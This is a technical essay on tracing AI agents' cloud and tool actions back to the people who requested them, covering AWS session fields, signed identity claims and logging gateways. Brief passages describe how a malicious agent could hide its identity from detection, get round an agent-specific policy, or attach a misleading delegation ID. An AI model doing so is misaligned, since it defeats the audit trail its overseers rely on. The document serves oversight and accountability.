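The more reliably a token connects an agent to its user, the more outsiders can learn about that user. Flanagan makes this objection in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), written after the San Francisco meeting. Somebody might use an agent to look for affordable housing, manage an illness or find a new contract without telling current clients. Websites can already track people's visits, but an agent's requests may also reveal the person's goals and constraints, and services that receive the same identifier could combine their data.

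One reply is to leave the person out of the token because, as Flanagan notes, a service can establish that an agent has the authority to do something without knowing who granted that authority. That may be enough for the service, but an investigator would not know who asked the agent to act.

Pseudonyms are a better compromise. Jones and colleagues advise including as little data as necessary and allow a token to represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user. The login service could call Ben "u-7K2P" at the tool server and "u-M94X" at an outside archive, and keep a private table that matches both to Ben. The company's investigator could use the table to identify him, but the two services couldn't use his name to link their records. The table would be sensitive, and the company would have to keep it for as long as the logs.

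A pseudonym for Ben isn't much use if the token also contains a fixed name for an agent that works only for him, because every service would see that name and could treat it as Ben's. The agent therefore also needs different names at different services. A list of earlier actors can also show outsiders how a company organizes its work, so the login service might replace those names with pseudonyms before a token leaves the company. When even the agent carrying a token shouldn't be able to read it, the standard requires the issuer to encrypt it for the recipient.

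Investigators need to link events across agents and time, whereas privacy requires keeping them apart. Otsuka and colleagues find no framework that meets both needs, and they doubt that cryptography can remove the conflict. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the contents, but observers can still see when it did so and at which service. Ben was using his employer's systems for his job, so his employer can reasonably keep a table that nobody should keep for the general public. The conflict is more severe for someone whose personal agent deals with dozens of unrelated companies.

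### The claim has to reach the log

A token helps an investigator only if the service that receives it logs the relevant claims. The tool server could validate Ben's token at 14:07, discard it and sign the DeleteBucket call as "agents-prod", as before. AWS records only certain claims, and only if the tool server uses the token to obtain its AWS credentials.

The tool server should log the token's subject, all its actors and its ID. Many programs written for human users record only the subject. If the tool server did that, its log would show that Ben deleted the bucket, and the record would look just like one produced by impersonation. The server shouldn't log the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might be able to use the token before it expired.

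Even if the tool server logged nothing, the login service's log can show that worker 5 obtained a token for Ben at 14:07:05, though not whether worker 5 used it. Auth0 recommends passing a stable ID, such as the agent's run number, through the login service, the agent's own systems and the calls to outside services, so that an investigator can connect the records. The investigator can follow the ID only as far as the last service that logs it.

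## Recording the requester in a shared role's session

The company in the deleted-bucket incident can get Ben's name into AWS's log without creating a role for every requester. Its three agents can keep using "agents-prod", with the same permissions, if the tool server attaches the requester's name each time it opens a session under that role. AWS then copies the name into the records of calls made in that session.

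The tool server opens a session by calling AssumeRole, the operation that returns temporary credentials. Three fields in that call can hold information about the person or agent behind it: the role session name, session tags and source identity. In the incident, the tool server filled in only the session name, which it always set to "tool-server".

### Session name, tags and source identity

The session name is a label of up to 64 characters that appears after the colon in `principalId`. If the tool server had set it to "clean-up-2.task-88", an investigator could have read the agent instance and the task from the record of the deletion. But a program can use one role's session to take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining. The new session gets a new name, and its records don't include the old one.

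Session tags are labelled values, such as "requester" with the value "ben". According to AWS's *Tag*, a session can have up to 50 tags, with labels of up to 128 characters and values of up to 256. Their combined size is also limited, because AWS compresses them into the session token along with any extra policies. AWS warns that a caller can't easily predict how much of this space a request will use.

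In role chaining, a tag passes to later sessions only if the caller marked it as "transitive", according to AWS's *transitiveTagKeys*. AWS also describes how administrators can restrict which tags a caller may set and which it may make transitive.

Tags are less convenient to search than session names because they appear in the record of the AssumeRole call, not in the record of the deletion. An investigator can match the two records exactly by the ID of the temporary key, which AWS writes in both.

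Source identity is a single value of 2 to 64 characters that identifies the person or program behind a session. AWS (2021) introduced it so that administrators could find out who had used a role without piecing together several log entries, possibly from several accounts. It stays the same through role chaining, and AWS logs it for most actions.

| | Session name | Session tags | Source identity |
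|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Usually the caller | The caller or a token issuer | The caller or a token issuer |
| Can it change during a session? | No | No | No |
| Does it carry over to another role? | No | Only tags marked transitive | Yes |
| Where it appears in CloudTrail | Records of the session's calls | Record of the call that opened the session | Record of the opening call and most later records |
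| Size | Up to 64 characters | Up to 50 tags, with values of up to 256 characters | 2 to 64 characters |

A token issuer can set tags or source identity by putting them in a signed token, which the caller then exchanges for AWS credentials. env0, which deploys cloud infrastructure for its customers, gives an example in *AWS Session Tags for OIDC* (2023). Its tokens already contained the email address of the person who started each deployment, but AWS couldn't check custom claims like that one at the time, so env0 added a claim in the format AWS uses for session tags. A program that receives such a token can't replace the email address without invalidating the signature.

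The company could use the three fields together, putting Ben's address in the source identity, the agent instance and task number in the session name, and anything longer in tags.

### Following a name from one role to the next

Before 2021, companies had to build their own systems to connect a role's actions to a person. AWS's *How to relate IAM role activity to corporate identity* (2021) describes the usual design, in which several small programs collected temporary key IDs from many logs and compared them in a database. According to Griggs's *Keep track of AWS user activity with SourceIdentity attribute*, an attacker could also deliberately break the trail of keys.

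Griggs, writing for the security company Red Canary, tested whether a source identity persists when a user switches roles. A test user took on one role with the source identity "followMe", used that session to take on a second role without setting a source identity, and then made an ordinary call. The record of that call still contained "followMe".

In the test, the record of the first AssumeRole call contained the value in both the request and AWS's response. The record of the second contained it only in the response, because the user hadn't typed it in the request but AWS still returned it. A search of only the requests would therefore miss the change of role, so Griggs recommends searching the responses.

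According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, however, CloudTrail doesn't capture source identity when an AWS service carries out an action on behalf of an employee. If the migration agent set up a job and an AWS service ran it that night, the investigator might find Ben's name only on the call that set up the job.

### A role that refuses unnamed sessions

A company can make the name compulsory with the role's trust policy, the document that determines who may take on the role. This one would suit "agents-prod":

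```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:SetSourceIdentity"],
    "Principal": {
      "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::222233334444:role/tool-server"
    },
    "Condition": {
      "StringLike": { "sts:SourceIdentity": "*@acme.example" }
    }
  }]
}
```

The principal is the tool server's own role, which may open a session and set the session's source identity. The condition allows this only if the source identity ends in "@acme.example". A call without a source identity fails, because a missing value doesn't match the pattern and AWS refuses any request that no statement allows.

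The condition has to cover both setting a source identity and assuming the role. In AWS's 2021 introduction, a sample policy applies it only to setting the source identity, and a separate statement lets the caller assume the role unconditionally. AWS describes this policy as making a source identity compulsory, but it seems to restrict which one a caller can give without stopping the caller from leaving it out. A company can check its own policy by trying to open a session without a source identity.

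The tool server's own session must not already have a source identity, because the value carries over to other roles and AWS rejects any attempt to change it. If an administrator had started the tool server with the source identity "tool-server", the server couldn't open a session for Ben. The tool server's role needs permission to set source identities, in addition to the permission in the trust policy above.

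Once a company's login service starts sending a source identity, new sessions will fail for every connected role whose trust policy lacks the `sts:SetSourceIdentity` permission. AWS suggests testing the change outside production first, or setting up a separate identity provider for the roles that need a source identity.

Engineers also can't use AWS's web console to switch to a role that requires a source identity. For "agents-prod" this is arguably a benefit, since nobody should use that role by hand.

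The policy checks the format of the name but not whether it belongs to the requester. The tool server could record Ben's work under "ana@acme.example" and AWS would accept it. AWS states that it doesn't control the value and that customers must control how callers provide it. The tool server should therefore take the name from a token it has validated rather than from the arguments of a tool call, because a language model writes those.

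### SageMaker Studio and the FinOps agent

In AWS's SageMaker Studio Classic, an environment where data scientists write and run code, several users can share one execution role. The log then lists only the role. *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity*, from AWS, describes a setting that puts each user's profile name in the source identity, so that each session of the shared role identifies the user profile behind it.

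Whether the name is passed on after that depends on which service the user calls. A training job takes the name from the session that created it and includes the name in its later calls. Amazon EMR, a service for processing large amounts of data, passes the name on only if an administrator has turned on a separate option. An agent that uses five AWS services could therefore leave a name in the records of only four, and the company would need to test each service to find the one that omits it.

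SageMaker doesn't record source identity at all for shared spaces, where several people work in the same environment.

The FinOps agent is closer to the company's situation. This AI agent, which AWS offers as a preview, helps companies understand their cloud spending. AWS's *Monitoring and observability* explains that people use it through a web application, where they all share one "operator role". AWS puts each user's ID in the source identity. The agent calls other AWS services under a different role, but those calls carry the same source identity. An administrator can therefore find everything a user started, including the agent's calls, with one search.

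This identifies the requester, though possibly not for everyone. The ID is an internal AWS identifier that begins with "AIDA" for an individual user account and "AROA" for someone working under a role. Ordinarily, an "AROA" identifier stands for the role, and AWS adds a colon and the session name to distinguish the people using it. A source identity can't contain a colon, so AWS may leave out the session name. If it does, two employees who reach the web application through the same role would have the same source identity. A company should check whether this happens before relying on the source identity.

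The source identity also doesn't show which of a user's tasks led to a call. CloudTrail records that somebody started a task or a conversation, but the conversation, the agent's reasoning and its tool calls are in a separate journal. If Ben had asked the FinOps agent two questions at the same time, an investigator would need that journal to tell which question led to which call.

### One session for several people

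The most serious failure occurs when a program opens a session for one person and then uses it for another. Suppose the company changes the tool server to send a source identity, but the server still stores credentials for an hour. At 13:52 the server receives a call for Ana and opens a session with the source identity "ana@acme.example". At 14:07 it receives the call to delete the bucket for Ben. The stored credentials for "agents-prod" are still valid, so the server reuses them, and the log shows that Ana deleted the bucket.

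Nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. The source identity is real, the trust policy approved it, and AWS can't detect that the work was for Ben. Even if the tool server detected the error, it couldn't correct the name, because a session's source identity is fixed. It would have been better for the company to record "tool-server" as the source identity, which at least wouldn't have pointed to the wrong person.

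The mistake is easy to make because storing credentials is normally good practice, and an ordinary program can look them up by role name because it uses the same identity for every call. The mistake is also easy to miss in testing, since a developer who tests the tool server alone will see the right name every time. A useful test needs two people making requests within the same hour.

The remedy is to open a separate session for each requester or task and to store the credentials accordingly. The company can choose how finely to divide them:

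| The tool server opens a session for each | What the session can show |
|---|---|
| Role | "agents-prod" and nothing more |
| Requester | Ben, but not which agent or task |
| Requester and agent instance | Ben and clean-up instance 2 |
| Requester, agent instance and task | Ben, clean-up instance 2 and task 88 |

The last row is the safest choice for agents. If the tool server opened a session for each task but not for each instance, the migration agent and clean-up instance 2 would share a session while working on the same migration. An instance that needs the same list of files for both Ana and Ben should request it twice, once in each session.

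More sessions mean more calls to AWS and more credentials to protect. If 200 employees each start five tasks a day and one instance handles each task, the tool server opens 1,000 sessions in an eight-hour day instead of eight. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, a session lasts at least 15 minutes. At 125 new sessions an hour, about 125 × 0.25 = 31 sets of credentials would be valid at any moment, or about 125 if sessions lasted an hour, compared with one before. The call to open each session also slightly delays the agent's first action.

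The 15-minute minimum is much longer than many tasks need. Deleting a bucket takes a few seconds, but a thief who copied the credentials could act under Ben's name until the 15 minutes are up.

Long tasks have the opposite problem, because they can outlast a session. An administrator can allow role sessions of up to 12 hours, but role chaining limits them to one hour. That limit applies here because the tool server uses its own role to assume "agents-prod". A migration that took three and a half hours would need at least four sessions, all with the same source identity and task number. The tool server therefore has to store both values with the task rather than rely on a session that will expire.

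These drawbacks seem minor for most companies. Getting the requester's identity to the tool server is harder. The server needs it before it can open the right session, and in the original incident no program sent it Ben's identity.

### Trusted identity propagation

Everything so far depends on the tool server sending the right name. Trusted identity propagation, AWS's method for passing a user's identity along with a role session, requires the tool server to have evidence for the name. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview* says that it adds "identity context" to a role to identify the user requesting access.

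The earlier form depends on IAM Identity Center, AWS's service for managing a company's employees and their access. AWS has published the steps for its command-line tool, and a program working for Ben could follow the same ones:

1. Ben signs in through the company's login service, and the program receives a token for him.
2. The program uses the token to open an ordinary role session.
3. From that session, it sends Ben's token to Identity Center, which exchanges it for another token. The new token contains a context assertion, a statement of Ben's user ID.
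4. The program opens another role session and attaches the assertion.
5. AWS adds Ben's user ID to that session.

The program can't just enter Ana's name, because it would need an assertion for her. It could still attach the wrong assertion, as it could with OAuth tokens.

CloudTrail records the user ID and the directory it comes from in the `onBehalfOf` field. The ID is a long string of letters and digits, so the investigator has to look it up in Identity Center. The field has no place for an agent or a task, so the company would still have to put those in the session name.

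AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* explains that some AWS services check what Ben himself may do, while others ignore his identity and apply the role's permissions. With services that ignore his identity, Ben's name would be in the log, but he would still have the shared role's extra permissions.

AWS isn't entirely consistent about which services log the user ID. AWS (2024) announced that every service using version 1.09 or later of CloudTrail's record format does. The documentation on role sessions says both that CloudTrail logs the ID for all of the role's actions and that not all services log the `onBehalfOf` field. The exceptions may be services that still use an older format. A company can check whether CloudTrail logs the ID for bucket deletions by deleting a test bucket and reading the record.

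The earlier form also requires a company to have its employees in Identity Center. In 2026, AWS expanded the role of outside identity providers. AWS (2026) announced in February that trust policies could check claims in tokens from Google, GitHub, CircleCI and Oracle's cloud. This gave companies more control over who could open a session, but they could check only the claims AWS had selected from those four providers.

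Since June, companies' own applications have been able to list the AWS accounts and roles assigned to a user who signed in through an outside login service, and get credentials for them (AWS, 2026). An agent that worked this way for Ben would use one of his roles instead of "agents-prod", so it would also lose any extra permissions that the shared role gives.

The extension that AWS launched in November went further by letting a company's own identity provider add claims to a token, which AWS then copies into the log. The user goes in `onBehalfOf`, and the circumstances of the request go in a new field, `transactionContext`. Steele had asked AWS for better handling of such claims five years earlier, and considers the result even better than that request. AWS's announcement includes examples with software build pipelines and risk scores. Steele built on the risk score example to record which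 AI agent was using an engineer's laptop.

### Steele's demonstration

Steele's demonstration, published on 1 December 2026, separates an engineer's calls from those of a coding agent that shares the engineer's AWS login. It first detects the agent, then proves the result to an identity provider, and finally gets that result into the log.

Steele's program detects coding agents by the environment variables they set to identify themselves to the tools they launch. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID` and Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. When someone needs AWS credentials, the program looks for these variables. If it finds one, that variable identifies both the running agent and the conversation the request came from.

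The proof is harder, because an agent with control of the laptop could replace the program with one that always reported a human user. Steele addresses this with App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac this year with macOS 27. With it, an application can produce a statement that a server can verify came from an unmodified copy of that application. The demonstration also protects the connection with a private key stored in the Mac's secure hardware, where only Steele's program can use it.

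The identity provider then issues a signed token with the user's name and the results of the detection. The program exchanges this token for AWS credentials, and AWS writes the claims in the records of the calls that follow. Steele published the record of one call, which includes these values:

| Field | Value in the demonstration | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `onBehalfOf.subject` | aidan | The user |
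| `onBehalfOf.issuer` | The address of Steele's identity provider | Who issued the token |
| `transactionContext`: `agent` | amp | The coding agent |
| `transactionContext`: `agent_session` | An Amp thread ID | The conversation behind the call |
| `transactionContext`: `device_serial` | The laptop's serial number | Where the agent ran |
| `transactionContext`: `agent_evidence` | env | How the program detected the agent |

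An investigator could use the thread ID to open the conversation in Amp and read what the engineer had asked for. Steele gives the example of a missing storage bucket.

The demonstration also avoids using one person's stored session for another caller. The program encrypts stored credentials and ties the encryption to the role and the result of the detection. If the engineer ran a command by hand at 10:00 and Amp ran one at 10:05, the program couldn't reuse the engineer's credentials for Amp. The company's tool server could similarly tie stored credentials to the requester and task.

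Steele describes the detection as "best-effort". A malicious agent could start a tool without the variables that reveal an agent's involvement and make it look as though another program had launched it. App Attest doesn't prevent this because it verifies only that the genuine program reported what it found, and the agent controls the evidence that program examines.

A record that names an agent is therefore better evidence than one that doesn't. Most coding agents have no reason to hide their identity, so a value such as "amp" will usually be right. But an engineer who wanted to blame Amp for a deletion could set the variable by hand before running the command. The investigator can check for this by looking for the command in the thread. A record without an agent's name doesn't show that a person typed the command, because an agent may have hidden its identity or the program may not recognize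 it.

This also limits what companies can do with the new claims. Steele points out that a policy could let a person read certain files but refuse the same request from that person's agent. Such a rule would keep a cooperative agent out of sensitive files, but a malicious one could get around it. Steele presents the design as a way to improve operations, not to lock down laptops.

An AI wrote all of the demonstration's code, and Steele hasn't reviewed it closely. The published record is good evidence that AWS's new fields can hold an agent's name and session, but not that the program around them is secure enough to use at work.

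### Who vouches for each field

How far an investigator can trust a field depends on who supplied its value. From weakest to strongest:

| Who vouches for the value | Fields | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The caller | `userAgent`; session name; tags and source identity that the caller sends in an AssumeRole call | A mistake or a lie by the tool server |
| A token issuer | Tags and source identity from a signed token; the user in `onBehalfOf`; the contents of `transactionContext` | A mistake by the login service, false information given to it, or the wrong token |
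| AWS | Role; temporary key ID; session start; time of the call; network address; the issuer whose token AWS accepted | An error in AWS's own systems |

Source identity appears in two rows. When the tool server sends it directly, it is only as reliable as the tool server, even though nobody can change it afterwards. When it comes from a signed token, the login service attests to it. The field looks the same in the deletion record in both cases, so the investigator has to check whether the session began with an AssumeRole call or with a token.

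The earlier form of the `onBehalfOf` field belongs somewhere between the last two rows. AWS supplies the user ID but usually relies on the company's login service to establish that it was Ben who signed in.

A signed claim in a token is only as reliable as the information the issuer had. Steele's identity provider signed the claim that the agent was Amp, but that information came from a program on the laptop, which had read it from an environment variable that Amp set. The `agent_evidence` value is useful because it records how the program identified the agent. Without it, a claim based on an agent's certificate would look the same in the log as one based on an environment variable, though the first deserves more trust. Other companies would do well to record a similar value.

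AWS's own fields are the most reliable but contain little information about people. They record which credential the caller used and when, and sometimes which company made the call. For example, if an outside supplier operates an agent in a customer's account through AWS's temporary delegated access, AWS adds the supplier's account number to the record in a field called `invokedByDelegate`. The customer would still have to ask the supplier which agent made the call and for whom.

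### The deletion with names in the record

Suppose the company adopts the November extension. The login service issues the tool server a token for Ben that also identifies clean-up instance 2 and task 88. It can do this because the agents have exchanged tokens at every handover. The tool server uses this token to open a session for that one task. The identity block in the record of the deletion might then contain:

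```
"type": "AssumedRole",
"principalId": "AROAEXAMPLEROLE:clean-up-2.task-88",
"accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY2",
"sessionContext": {
  "sessionIssuer": { "userName": "agents-prod" }
},
"onBehalfOf": {
  "subject": "ben@acme.example",
  "subjectType": "user",
  "issuer": "login.acme.example"
},
"transactionContext": {
  "IdentityProvider": {
    "agent": "clean-up-2",
    "task": "88",
    "agent_evidence": "certificate"
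  }
}
```

The role is still "agents-prod", but the investigator can now answer four of the five questions. According to the login service, Ben made the request, clean-up instance 2 acted on it, and the work belonged to task 88. AWS confirms which credential was used. Because the tool server used that credential for only one task, the credential's ID is no longer shared with an hour of other people's work.

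The session name repeats the agent and task named in the token. The tool server wrote the session name separately, so a mismatch, such as "clean-up-1.task-91", would tell the investigator that the server had attached the wrong token or chosen the wrong name. A match makes a mix-up less likely, but only if the server didn't copy the session name from the token.

All of Steele's values are simple strings, so the company might have to flatten the chain of agents into one string. For the longer version of Ben's request, the login service could write "migration, clean-up-2, worker-5" in a single claim.

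Someone who stole this session's credentials could still use them before they expired, and the record would show the same names.

The record also contains nothing about Carla. The login service could add her approval number as another claim, but AWS would copy it into the log without checking what she had approved.

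## Recording tool calls at a gateway

AWS's log can include Ben's name because AWS opens sessions and provides fields for his name. Many other services do neither. Suppose the company's agents also create invoices through a billing service that accepts only one API key and logs every call as "key 1". A token with Ben's name doesn't help because the service has nowhere to record the name.

The company can record the name before the call leaves its systems. It puts a tool gateway between the agents and the billing service, gives the key only to the gateway, and has the gateway log who was behind each call. The billing service's log stays the same, but the gateway's log has the missing information. A gateway can sit in front of AWS too, and the company could turn its tool server into one.

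*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway that works this way in production, in front of dozens of MCP servers. Before it existed, each server team set up its own authentication and logging, so finding out which user had called which tool, and on whose behalf, meant comparing incompatible logs from a dozen systems. During a later security review, one query of the gateway's log showed what every agent had done for every user in the past month. This is the builders' own account of their system. They write that the standards were mature and that the hard part was getting every team to use the gateway.

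### One call, step by step

Suppose the tool server had been a gateway on the day of the incident, and clean-up instance 2 deleted the bucket while working for Ben:

1. At 13:30 the chat application sends Ben's request to the migration agent and registers it with the gateway, using a token for Ben. The gateway checks the token and issues a delegation ID, `del-88`, which it stores with Ben's name, the agent's name and the time.
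2. At 14:04 the migration agent tells the gateway that it is passing part of the work to clean-up instance 2. The gateway issues a second ID, `del-88a`, and stores `del-88` as its parent.
3. At 14:07 clean-up instance 2 sends the gateway a request to delete the bucket. It authenticates with its own certificate and presents a token that names Ben. The gateway checks both and looks up the delegation this instance is working under.
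4. The gateway checks that Ben may use the shared role "agents-prod".
5. It maps AWS's name for the operation, DeleteBucket, to a common verb, "delete".
6. It attaches `del-88a` to the call in its own log, notes that it is about to act, and forwards the call with the shared role's credentials.
7. AWS replies, and the gateway writes the full record, including the outcome and AWS's request ID.

If the gateway crashes before AWS replies, the bucket could already be gone. Without the note in step 6, the gateway would then have no record of the call.

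The steps for the billing service are the same, except that the gateway attaches the API key in step 6. In Kumar and colleagues' system, administrators give the gateway such keys in advance, and the agents never receive them. An agent therefore can't print the key while debugging, and a contractor can't copy it from the agent's configuration file.

Kumar and colleagues think most designs get step 4 wrong. Without it, anyone who can reach the tool gets all the permissions of the shared account. But their check covers only whether Ben may use the account. They leave decisions about particular files and records to the service behind the gateway, which in this case can identify only the shared account. So neither the gateway nor AWS checks whether Ben himself may delete "finance-exports", and a company that wants this check has to add its own rule.

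### What the record contains

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose a common format for gateway records. They work at Splunk, Cisco's log analysis business, and also ran the simulation that showed how poorly log matching can work. In their format, the record of the deletion might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-10T14:07:12Z",
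  "event_id": "gw-5521",
  "delegation_id": "del-88a",
  "delegation_parent_id": "del-88",
  "principal": { "user_id": "ben@acme.example" },
  "agent": {
    "agent_id": "clean-up",
    "instance_id": "clean-up-2"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "s3", "operation": "DeleteBucket" },
  "action": { "semantic": "delete", "outcome": "success" },
  "resource": { "type": "bucket", "id": "finance-exports" },
  "labels": {
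    "task": "88",
    "aws_request_id": "79104EXAMPLEB723",
    "aws_access_key_id": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY"
  }
}
```

Only seven of these fields are compulsory: the time, event ID, delegation ID, user, agent, tool and action. The instance ID and the parent delegation are optional, but an investigator would need the instance ID to tell the two clean-up instances apart and the parent delegation to link the deletion to Ben's original request. A company that wants to use the records for attribution should make both compulsory.

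The format has no field for an approval, a credential or the cloud provider's request ID. The example puts the credential and the request ID under `labels`, which can hold anything a company wants to add.

The basic verbs are "read", "write", "share" and "invoke", and companies can add others such as "delete". The gateway assigns them by fixed rules, without looking at the content of files or prompts. For example, "get" and "download" both become "read". An investigator can then search for everything the agents deleted for Ben in both AWS and the billing service without knowing each service's vocabulary. The gateway should also keep the service's own name for the operation, because the verb alone doesn't distinguish deleting a file from deleting a bucket.

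Mishra and Sharad argue that adding a delegation ID to each record isn't enough, and set out five rules for using it:

| Rule | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A delegation ID always refers to the same grant of authority | Someone reuses `del-88` for Ana's next task, and a search for Ben's task also finds Ana's |
| Delegation IDs are separate from trace IDs | Ben's copy on Tuesday and his deletion on Thursday look like two unrelated tasks |
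| Each handover keeps its link to the original delegation | A search for Ben's request misses what the clean-up instance did |
| Actions and resources have the same names for every tool | An investigator needs a different search for each service |
| Each ID is tied to an authenticated user and to the circumstances in which the gateway issued it | An agent can record its deletion under somebody else's task |

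They limit the last rule to records that have to serve as evidence, but it seems just as important for an ordinary investigation.

The parent links let an investigator collect everything done under a request, however many agents took part. A search for delegation *d* returns every event recorded under *d* or any delegation that descends from it. For Ben's request, those delegations are `del-88` and `del-88a`. If clean-up instance 2 had passed the deletion to a worker under `del-88b`, the search would also find the worker's calls, even if they had a different trace ID.

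Each record can hold only one delegation and one user, so an instance that needs the same list of files for Ana and Ben should request it once for each user, as with role sessions.

When a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records "unbound/unknown" instead of leaving the field empty. An empty field could mean that nobody had delegated the work, that an agent had lost the ID, or that the gateway had failed to record it. An explicit value shows that the gateway looked for a delegation and didn't find one. It also lets the company measure how often this happens. If 30 of the 1,000 calls that the gateway handles in a week are "unbound/unknown", 3% have no known requester, and the company can look for the agent responsible.

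### Why the gateway should issue the identifier

Letting each agent send a delegation ID with its call would be easier but less reliable, because an agent can send the wrong one. A language model might copy an ID from an earlier conversation, or a compromised agent might choose one that makes its action look harmless. If the record contains `del-89`, the agent supplied that ID but may have been working under a different delegation.

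An ID from the gateway is stronger evidence because the gateway checked Ben's token and the agent's credential when it issued the ID. Mishra and Sharad therefore separate what the gateway established, such as the user, the tool and the time, from what the agent supplied, such as a description of its task. If the two conflict, the gateway's value takes precedence, and the gateway can record the conflict as a warning sign. In the example record, the gateway would have to mark the labels it wrote, since agents can also supply labels.

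The company can also search for delegation IDs that appear with two different users. This would catch an agent that put Ana's work under Ben's ID, but not one that confused two of Ben's own migrations, because the user would be the same in both.

As with tokens, an instance that works on several delegations at once can attach the wrong delegation's ID to a call. The gateway can reject only an ID that it never gave to that instance. The company can spare the instance from having to choose an ID by starting a separate instance, or at least opening a separate connection, for each delegation.

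### The cost of the extra fields

Mishra and Sharad measured the overhead in a small local deployment. Agents built with the LangGraph framework ran each of the three workflows from the simulation 50 times, producing about 70,000 events, or roughly 470 per run.

| | Ordinary record | Record with delegation fields |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each event | 341 bytes | 588 bytes |
| Added delay, median | None | 0.01 ms |
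| Added delay, 95th percentile | None | 0.29 ms |
| Steps needed to write a query | 6 to 14 | 1 to 3 |

The extra 247 bytes make each record 72% larger. For a company whose agents make a million calls a day, that adds about 90 GB a year before compression, which is not much for an audit log. The added delay is tiny compared with the second or more that a language model takes to respond. That delay includes only attaching the delegation and writing the event, so a gateway on a separate machine would also add network round-trip time. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to grow at production volumes.

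The delegation fields made queries easier to write, but queries took about as long with them as without them. To find everything an agent did under one request, an analyst can filter by delegation ID instead of combining several logs, translating their terms and choosing a time limit. The researchers counted the steps for each kind of query themselves and didn't test the queries with analysts, but there is little doubt that using the delegation fields takes fewer steps.

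### Joining the gateway's log to the cloud log

The gateway's record shows that it sent a call on Ben's behalf and received a reply, while AWS's record shows what happened to the bucket. To match the two records, an investigator needs a value that appears in both.

The best identifier to record is the request ID, which AWS writes in the `requestID` field of the CloudTrail record. According to AWS, S3 returns a pair of request IDs in every response, even when the request fails. In Python, the gateway can read the first from `response['ResponseMetadata']['RequestId']`. It should save only the IDs. AWS advises against logging whole requests and responses in production because large ones can slow an application down. Other AWS services, including Lambda and DynamoDB, also return a request ID, according to http.dev, a reference site for web developers.

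In the incident, the CloudTrail record of the deletion would contain:

```
"eventName": "DeleteBucket",
"requestID": "79104EXAMPLEB723",
"userIdentity": { "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY" }
```

The investigator searches the gateway's log for "79104EXAMPLEB723" and finds the record that lists Ben, clean-up instance 2 and `del-88a`. The match doesn't depend on the time of the call or on how many other tasks were running.

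One tool call may need many AWS requests. If an agent asks the gateway to empty a bucket with 400 files, the gateway may have to save hundreds of request IDs. It is more convenient to open a separate role session for each task, because the temporary key's ID then links all the session's AWS records to that task. If tasks share one session, only the request ID can separate the calls.

The company can also compare the two logs routinely:

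| Gateway record | AWS record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The call went through the gateway, and the gateway's record identifies the requester |
| Yes | No | The call never reached AWS, or CloudTrail doesn't log that kind of call |
| No | Yes | The call didn't go through the gateway, or the gateway failed to save its record |

The last row matters most. If only the gateway should have credentials for "agents-prod", an AWS record without a match may be the first sign that somebody has stolen them. A lost reply can also leave an AWS record without a match. If AWS deletes the bucket but the connection fails before the reply arrives, the gateway never receives the request ID. Its note from step 6 would still show that it had sent such a call at 14:07.

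AWS also runs its own gateway, the AWS MCP Server, through which agents can call its services. In AWS's sample record, CloudTrail logs the tool call with an exact copy of the agent's request, an MCP session ID and a request ID. If the user signed in through OAuth, later API calls carry an identifier for that sign-in session, so an investigator can trace the calls back to it. The sample is a data event, which a company's trails don't record by default. Tool names in the log may also lack the prefix used in the agent's program, so a search for the full name can miss them.

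### When the two logs have no identifier in common

If the billing service returns no request ID and logs only the key, time and amount of each invoice, the gateway may still be able to put its own ID in the call. Many services store text that the caller supplies, such as a reference number on an invoice. For Kubernetes, DevToCash's *Audit Trails for DevOps AI Agents* (2026) puts a run ID in the user-agent text, which the Kubernetes audit log records at every level of detail. Any client can set this text to anything, so DevToCash recommends having the gateway set it for the agent.

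If the service has no such field, the investigator has to match the logs by time and content. Suppose the gateway creates an invoice every 20 seconds on average, at random times, and the two systems' clocks agree to within a second. The chance that another invoice falls within a second of the one under investigation is 1 − e^(−2/20), or about 10%. Comparing the amounts would resolve most of those cases. The gateway could also wait for each reply before sending the next invoice, so that both logs list them in the same order, though this would slow down busy agents.

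A wrong match does less harm with a gateway than without one, because the gateway has already recorded that it sent an invoice for Ben under `del-88a`. It is still uncertain which entry in the billing service's log resulted from that action.

### Traces and SARC

A company that already uses OpenTelemetry could carry `del-88a` in its traces, which Mishra and Sharad accept. But OpenTelemetry doesn't define who may issue a delegation ID, how it relates to a parent delegation, or what a missing ID means. The company would still need the five rules and a gateway to apply them.

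Traces also usually last only 7 to 30 days, according to DevToCash, while companies keep audit records for years. If the finance team noticed the missing bucket in March, four months after the deletion, the trace would probably be gone. The gateway's record should therefore contain everything the investigator needs, with the trace ID as an optional pointer to more detail.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, takes a different approach. SARC stands for State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints, and is a design for agents that have to follow regulations. Every action gets an attribution record with six parts:

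| Part | Value for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Call chain | Ben, migration agent, clean-up instance 2 |
| Planner | The agent that chose to delete the bucket |
| Executor | Clean-up instance 2 |
| Tool | Delete bucket |
| Authority | What everyone in the chain was permitted to do |
| Constraints evaluated | The rules that the system checked, with the results |

It is also useful to record the planner. If the migration agent told clean-up instance 2 to delete the bucket, the migration agent is the planner. If it asked only for an empty bucket and clean-up instance 2 decided to delete it, clean-up instance 2 is the planner. Mishra and Sharad's format doesn't make this distinction. A gateway can't easily make it either, because it receives the final call but not the decision behind it, so the planner's name has to come from the software that runs the agents.

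The authority is the intersection of all the permissions in the chain. Suppose Ben may list and delete files but not delete buckets, while both agents may do all three:

{list, delete files} ∩ {list, delete files, delete buckets} ∩ {list, delete files, delete buckets} = {list, delete files}

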